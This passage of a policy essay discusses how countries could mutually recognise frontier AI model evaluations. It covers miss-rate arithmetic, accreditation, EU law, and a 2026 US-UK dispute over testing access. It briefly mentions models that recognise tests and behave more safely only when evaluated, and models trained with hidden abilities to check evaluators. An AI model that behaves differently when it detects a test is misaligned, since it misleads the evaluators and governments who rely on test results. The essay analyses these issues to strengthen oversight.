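More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test setup that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. But if institutes publish such a test so that others can repeat it, the next generation of models may learn to recognize it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations during training may make them behave more safely in tests, even if they never mention being tested.

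### What a comparison between laboratories would measure

In chemistry and medicine, organizers check laboratories by sending them identical samples and comparing the results. The 2024 pilot did nearly the same for AI on a small scale, but the institutes coordinated their work throughout. In a stricter scheme, each institute would receive the same frozen model and tasks, and submit its results before seeing anyone else's.

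A scheme for comparing evaluations could measure how much one institute's score varies when it repeats the test and how much scores vary between institutes. It should also have every institute score the same transcripts. If the institutes agree on those scores but get different results from their own runs, the difference comes from the setup or the elicitation. If they disagree on the transcripts, they need clearer scoring rules or better judges.

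The organizers could also give the institutes a model trained to have a hidden ability and see whether they find it. Researchers already train models with hidden objectives or knowledge to study whether others can detect them. The organizers would know the right answer, whereas evaluators testing a new frontier model have no known answer to check their results against. An institute that failed to find the ability would learn that its negative results deserve less trust.

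Agreement between institutes would not be enough to show that their results are accurate. Suppose five institutes test a model's hacking ability and get scores of 30, 31, 32, 33 and 55 percent. In a radio test, the laboratory with the highest result would be suspected of error. But if the fifth institute's transcripts show that the model solved the tasks without cheating, 55 percent is the best estimate of what the model can do, and the other four institutes underestimated it. Rewarding institutes for matching the average would encourage them to stop testing too early.

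Success in such a scheme would also be only partial evidence that an institute can evaluate the newest models well. Those models may need different elicitation, and institutes can test them only if developers give them access.

### Which results another country could use

Evaluations differ a good deal in how much of the work another country could reuse.

| Type of evaluation | What another country could reuse | What may still differ |
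|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions with exact answers | The score, if the model version, prompts and software match | Whether the questions leaked into training |
| Hacking challenges with a checkable goal | Records of successful attacks | Tools, attempts, budget, internet access |
| Open-ended answers | Transcripts, which it can score again | Judges, languages, views of what is harmful |
| Attempts to break safeguards | Any method that worked | Testers' skill and time |
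| Studies of whether AI helps people do something dangerous | The data | Participants and the help they had without AI |
| Tests of how a model tends to behave | Transcripts of bad behavior | Realism and whether the model recognized the test |

Fixed question sets are the evaluations most like a radio test. After the pilot teams corrected their software, their math scores were within two points of each other. But these tests tend to be the least informative about severe risks, because a model that knows facts about viruses may not be able to guide someone through laboratory work. They are more useful for screening. If a model does badly on well-designed questions despite good elicitation, a country with few specialists can reasonably give it lower priority for expensive tests.

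For the other types, evidence of danger transfers much better than evidence of safety. If British evaluators record a model breaking into a realistic network without cheating, Japan does not need to repeat the test to know that the model can do it. If the model fails, Japanese officials need to know how many attempts it had, which tools it used, how skilled the evaluators were and whether it was trying. Governments could therefore start accepting one another's warnings before they accept one another's assurances that a model is safe.

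## How mutual recognition of frontier model evaluations could work

If British evaluators find that a model is safe, Japan could rely on their work to different degrees. It could read the British report, count British test data as its own, let a British evaluator apply Japanese rules, or let Britain's release decision apply in Japan too.

### Four designs

| What a country accepts | What it receives | Who decides on release | After a missed danger | After the model changes |
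|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Findings and a description of the tests | The receiving country | The sender warns its partners, and each decides what to do | The report describes only the old version |
| Test data | Full records, which count as the country's own | The receiving country, using its own threshold | It stops accepting that evaluator's data and tests again | The data lapse if the change exceeds agreed limits |
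| Accredited evaluators | A verdict on whether the model meets the receiving country's rules | The foreign evaluator, unless the country overrules it | The accreditation body suspends the evaluator, and the country can block the model | The evaluator judges whether its certificate still holds |
| Release decisions | Permission to release under the foreign country's rules | The foreign government | The country invokes a safeguard clause | The foreign government decides whether to look again |

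Sharing evaluation reports is reliance rather than recognition, and it requires little more than a confidentiality agreement. The American and British AI safety institutes went further in 2024 by jointly testing a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The danger of sharing reports is that an official with few experts to consult may treat every favorable report as an approval, so the country accepts another state's release decision without choosing to.

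Countries could accept each other's test data without changing their own thresholds, as they do with chemicals under the OECD system. Suppose a model solves 35 of 100 hacking tasks in a British test. If Britain treats 40 as dangerous and Japan treats 30 as dangerous, Britain would clear the model and Japan would stop it, using the same records. Britain would have to give Japan enough detail to know how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to solve the tasks.

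Under the telecom annex to the US-EU mutual recognition agreement, accredited evaluators applied the importing side's rules. This works well when the rules are precise. If Japanese law banned "unacceptable" risks without defining them, a British evaluator would have to decide what Japan finds unacceptable, so how strict the Japanese rule was would depend on the evaluator.

Aviation regulators come close to accepting each other's release decisions. When the American regulator, the FAA, approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, European and other authorities relied heavily on its work. Boeing had made some flight-control software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know by how much. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the plane first, Europe a day later and the FAA a day after that. European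 regulators then did their own review and let the plane fly again two months after the FAA did.

So the other regulators could still act, but only after people had died. A safeguard clause would be even weaker for AI models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Governments can ground an aircraft, but they cannot recall a model once its weights are public.

The 737 MAX also shows why an agreement has to deal with updates. It could list the changes that invalidate an evaluation result, such as further training, new tools or weaker safeguards. It could also give each result an expiry date, since better elicitation can make an unchanged model more capable. The European code similarly has developers update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

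### How often a dangerous model would get through

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability and each evaluator has a 20 percent chance of missing it. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured the miss rate for real frontier models.

| Rule | Calculation | Dangerous model gets through |
|---|---|---|
| It must pass two independent tests | 0.2 × 0.2 | 4% |
| It must pass one recognized test | 0.2 | 20% |
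| The developer may try two evaluators and use either pass | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 | 36% |
| It must pass one test with pooled resources, which halve the miss rate | 0.2 ÷ 2 | 10% |

Recognition that removes a second compulsory test makes a miss five times as likely, or nine times as likely if the developer can also pick the evaluator. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) lists preventing "regulatory venue shopping" among the reasons to make countries' rules more consistent. But consistent rules don't prevent it if developers can shop among evaluators instead. An agreement could assign the evaluator, or it could require developers to disclose every test they started and count any failure as a failure everywhere.

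A country with no evaluators of its own, by contrast, gains from recognition. Without it, the country tests nothing and every dangerous model gets through. One recognized test cuts the share that gets through from 100 to 20 percent, and a pooled test cuts it to 10 percent. Recognition therefore hurts mainly countries that would otherwise have done a competent second test.

Separate national tests also leave people facing more than a 4 percent risk. If Britain and Japan each test the model and decide only for their own markets, the chance that both admit it is 4 percent, but the chance that at least one does is 36 percent. That may be acceptable if the danger is bad medical advice, because a Japanese mistake mostly harms Japanese patients. But if the model helps people attack computers or build weapons, release in one market may be enough to endanger both countries. They would then be safer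 accepting one assigned evaluator, with a 20 percent risk, than testing separately and ignoring each other's results. They would be safest if a failed test in either country stopped the release in both, which brings the risk back to 4 percent.

Requiring more tests also blocks more safe models. If two evaluators each wrongly fail 5 percent of safe models, and their errors are independent, requiring approval from both would block almost 10 percent of them. Developers would reasonably want a quick way to appeal.

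### When evaluators make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the two evaluators make mistakes independently. But a danger that one evaluator misses is probably harder to find, so the other is more likely to miss it too. The next table keeps each evaluator's overall miss rate at 20 percent and changes only how often they miss the same danger.

| Chance that the second evaluator misses what the first missed | Must pass both | May use either pass |
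|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4% | 36% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 80% | 16% | 24% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

If a second test misses 50 percent of the problems the first test missed, the two tests together are no better than one pooled test with half the miss rate. Above 50 percent, the pooled test is better. At 100 percent, the second test catches nothing new and is a waste of money. The developer also gains nothing by shopping for an evaluator, because all evaluators give the same answer.

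Frontier evaluators could make the same mistakes because they may use the same public tasks or AI judge, and a model that recognizes tests could fool all of them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in it could affect every institute that uses it.

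The work that makes recognition possible also makes a second test less valuable. Governments could therefore accept each other's routine tests and spend the time saved on different ones. If Britain has already run the standard hacking tasks, Japanese experts would learn more from a week of trying unusual attacks than from repeating those tasks.

### What existing law and accreditation allow

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act already allows an assessment body from outside the EU to do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with the body's country. The body must meet the requirements for European notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". This is the design that accepts accredited evaluators, because the foreign body would apply European rules.

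Article 39 does not help with frontier models, however. Notified bodies assess high-risk systems, although companies may assess most stand-alone ones, such as hiring software, themselves. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the act gives notified bodies no role in that supervision. A British laboratory might one day certify a face recognition system for Europe under Article 39, but it could not certify the next version of Claude.

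Other provisions leave more room for foreign evaluations. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The code of practice asks developers to use qualified outside evaluators, who do not have to be European. A developer could therefore hire a British evaluator and send the results to the AI Office without a treaty. The AI Office would not have to accept the conclusions, so this is closer to sharing reports than to mutual recognition.

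In 2000, 36 accreditation bodies from 28 economies signed a worldwide arrangement under ILAC, their international association for laboratory work. Members regularly evaluate one another and promise to treat each other's accreditations as equal to their own. The IAF ran a similar arrangement for certifiers, and the two organizations have agreed to merge.

A British AI evaluator could apply to UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, which would assess it against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The evaluator would have to show that its method measures what it is supposed to, state the uncertainty of its results and compare them with other laboratories' results. UKAS would accredit it only for particular tests, because a laboratory that measures hacking ability well might know nothing about biological viruses.

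This would help a Japanese regulator judge the evaluator's competence but would not oblige the regulator to accept the results, because the arrangement binds accreditation bodies, not governments. China's national accreditation body is also a member, but the FCC is still going to stop recognizing Chinese laboratories.

Accreditation also needs an agreed method to check against, and UKAS has few such methods so far for the most dangerous capabilities. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that standards could give evaluations a comparable baseline. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, promised that the AI Security Institute would take a significant role in shaping technical standards.

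Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UKAS certify private evaluators against requirements the institute helps write. They also want domestic firms to test AI for some critical infrastructure. That is understandable for a power grid, but if every country did the same, mutual recognition would not apply where a mistake could do the most damage.

### Proposals for recognition

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries rather than companies or models. An international organization would check whether each country's regulator enforces common minimum standards on its own developers. Certified countries would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries and would stop exporting specialized AI chips to those countries. The proposal borrows from aviation, where an international body audits national regulators and the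 United States stops airlines from adding American routes if their home regulator falls short.

This proposal would give countries a reason to accept each other's release decisions, because someone would have examined the regulators who make them. The trade restrictions would also solve the problem Scharpf identified with process rules, since a country could no longer gain customers by ignoring how its developers train their models. But AI will soon help make almost everything, and customs officers could hardly trace which model helped design a washing machine. Controlling chips is more practical. A certificate would also show only that a regulator has sound procedures, and the FAA would surely have earned one in 2017, the year it certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

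Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a plan that starts with the national institutes. Each country would gradually add requirements for its developers, from risk assessments before large training runs to a "release gate", where a regulator uses independent tests to decide whether a model can launch. The network of institutes would develop into an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would first run evaluations, then monitor countries' compliance and eventually inspect data centers. Only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips.

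Chips give this plan leverage because only one to three companies in the world can perform many of the steps in making them. But the plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing. Belfield accepts that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, changed this. The agency might also arrive late, since Belfield expects such institutions to take "years or decades". The AI Security Institute recently told the British government that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

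Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026), the most recent proposal, calls on governments to require official testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would also agree on test specifications, evidence, evaluators' qualifications and joint exercises, so that they could recognize credible assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent". They would still make the consequential decisions themselves.

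Microsoft sells AI in nearly every country and would save money if one test counted in many, but its condition for recognition is stricter than the WTO's. The WTO asks only whether a foreign rule adequately meets the importer's aims, while Microsoft would require both the rules and the test methods to match. Few pairs of countries could meet that condition today for a whole evaluation, though they could start with individual tests. The summary of the proposal does not define "equivalent", so a committee under commercial pressure could read the word loosely. California's wording for incident reports, "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than", at least makes clear that any substantial difference must be on the stricter side.

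### What a country gives up when it stops testing

A country that accepts foreign evaluation results for long enough may lose the ability to judge them. Its specialists will leave for institutes that still test models, and its officials will no longer notice when a report is weak. This is a stronger objection than cost, because the loss is hard to reverse.

If Japan accepted British results but independently repeated a random quarter of the tests, and blocked any model that failed, a dangerous model would get through 16 percent of the time instead of 20. That is a small improvement for any single model. The main benefit is that Japan would keep its experts in practice and learn how often the British evaluators miss something. The single audit program for medical devices still has no such figure for its auditors.

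Critics can also object that a government may be lenient with its own developers. An American agency that fails an American model delays one of the country's most valuable companies, perhaps while a Chinese competitor catches up. Requiring at least one evaluator from outside the developer's home country would reduce this bias, but that evaluator would need access to the model, which the home government may be able to block.

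Others think the science is too immature for any recognition. It is too immature for countries to accept each other's release decisions, but they will use foreign test results anyway, because most cannot test frontier models themselves. A written agreement on what a report must contain would be better than informal trust. It should also specify what happens if a partner relaxes its rules. Otherwise, that change could lower a country's own requirement without a vote in its parliament.

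### How Washington interrupted British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. In September 2026, it lost access to some of them at the American government's request.

The US government had been taking more control over new models for months. In May it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By late June, Anthropic had revoked access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a Commerce Department directive. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term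 model". In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) said that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic then offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organizations, not to the British institute. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Two days later, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

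Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

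On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision, and credited private lobbying by Narayan (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), so the first accounts of the reversal all relied on the *Telegraph*'s report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The real interruption was probably longer, since Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1.

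Accounts also differ on how firm the American demand was. *Politico* called it a request, while Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models. Anthropic seems to have complied without a public legal order. The reversal allows developers to share models with Britain but does not require them to, so the institute now depends on the goodwill of the companies and the White House.

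None of these accounts mentions American doubts about the quality of British testing. A model that finds security flaws is most valuable to whoever gets it first, so even a close ally may want a head start. Joint exercises and accreditation, which build trust in evaluators, would not have prevented this dispute.

A recognition agreement would therefore need a clause on access. The clause could, for example, give the home government exclusive access to a model for ten days, then require it to give its partners' evaluators access and delay the release until they have results. Developers would dislike the delay, and the US government might refuse to bind itself. But without such a clause, partners could lose the chance to independently test unusually powerful new models, which are the ones they would most want to test.

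If Britain had accepted American results, it would not have needed access, but it would have had to trust a test without knowing its requirements.

### Secret tests

In August 2026 the White House went over its framework for vetting new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but it had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The review applies only to closed models, which developers keep under their own control (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*). A country that admitted only models with American clearance would therefore shut out open models, whatever their risks. If it exempted them, it would leave them unreviewed, as the United States does.

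Some secrecy in evaluations is necessary. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may itself help someone make one, and developers could train models to pass a published test. Governments also have classified knowledge about weapons that lets them design better tests than any private evaluator could. But Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

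Secrecy makes the more cautious designs harder to use. A country needs transcripts and methods, the most sensitive material, to accept another country's test data, but only a yes or no to accept its release decision. Governments that cannot show each other their evidence may therefore end up accepting each other's release decisions, which requires the most trust.

A partner could check a secret test in other ways. It could send the American evaluators a model with a hidden ability and see whether they find that ability, without learning how they looked. A few of its officials could get security clearance and read the full records in the United States. It could run its own confidential questions on the model being evaluated at an American site and receive only the score. These checks would have shown Britain whether the American tests were competently run, but not whether American officials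 acted on the results.

Theft is another reason to limit access. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told *The Guardian* that AI companies could not prevent "an adversarial country from stealing the models". Every institute that holds a copy of the weights gives thieves another target, so ten countries sharing one test would face less risk of theft than ten with their own copies. The argument is weaker when evaluators use the model remotely and the weights never leave the developer.

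### Recognition between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept the other's release decisions or evaluators soon. Each would have to trust a testing laboratory that a rival government could instruct to pass a dangerous model or copy a valuable one. The FCC has decided to reject Chinese testing laboratories even for doorbells and phones, although it could check their results by buying the product and testing it.

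China and the United States could still exchange warnings. If a Chinese institute reported that an American model gave working instructions for making a pathogen, American officials could enter the same prompts and see what the model did, without having to trust the institute. This check would also expose false alarms meant to delay a competitor.

Open models also make some cooperation unnecessary. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so American and British evaluators can test them without asking the Chinese government, but only after release, when nobody can recall the model. Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with closed American models. An agreement on testing before release would therefore require both sides to give up something new, and the US government would probably think it was giving up more.

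The Cold War offers a precedent for rivals who don't trust each other's measurements. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site with their own equipment, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. The two governments were trying to settle how to verify a treaty limit on the size of underground tests, and they ratified the treaty two years later. They gave each other enough access to produce their own results instead of accepting the other side's. The AI equivalent would be for each side to test the other's model with its own questions, at the developer's site and under supervision. A model's answers would be harder to interpret than the size of a nuclear explosion, which both sides can calculate.

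A third country might do the testing instead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain's institute could be an "honest broker" because neither AI superpower created it. Its expertise supports the idea, but China may doubt its neutrality because Britain is an American ally and depends on the White House for access to American models.

British prime minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which includes both countries, to agree on an AI compact while Britain chairs the group in 2027. His principles include independent verification of how companies develop AI. A promise to share evidence of severe dangers would be a realistic start, since no government would have to accept a rival's assurance. The leaders are due to meet in November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act.
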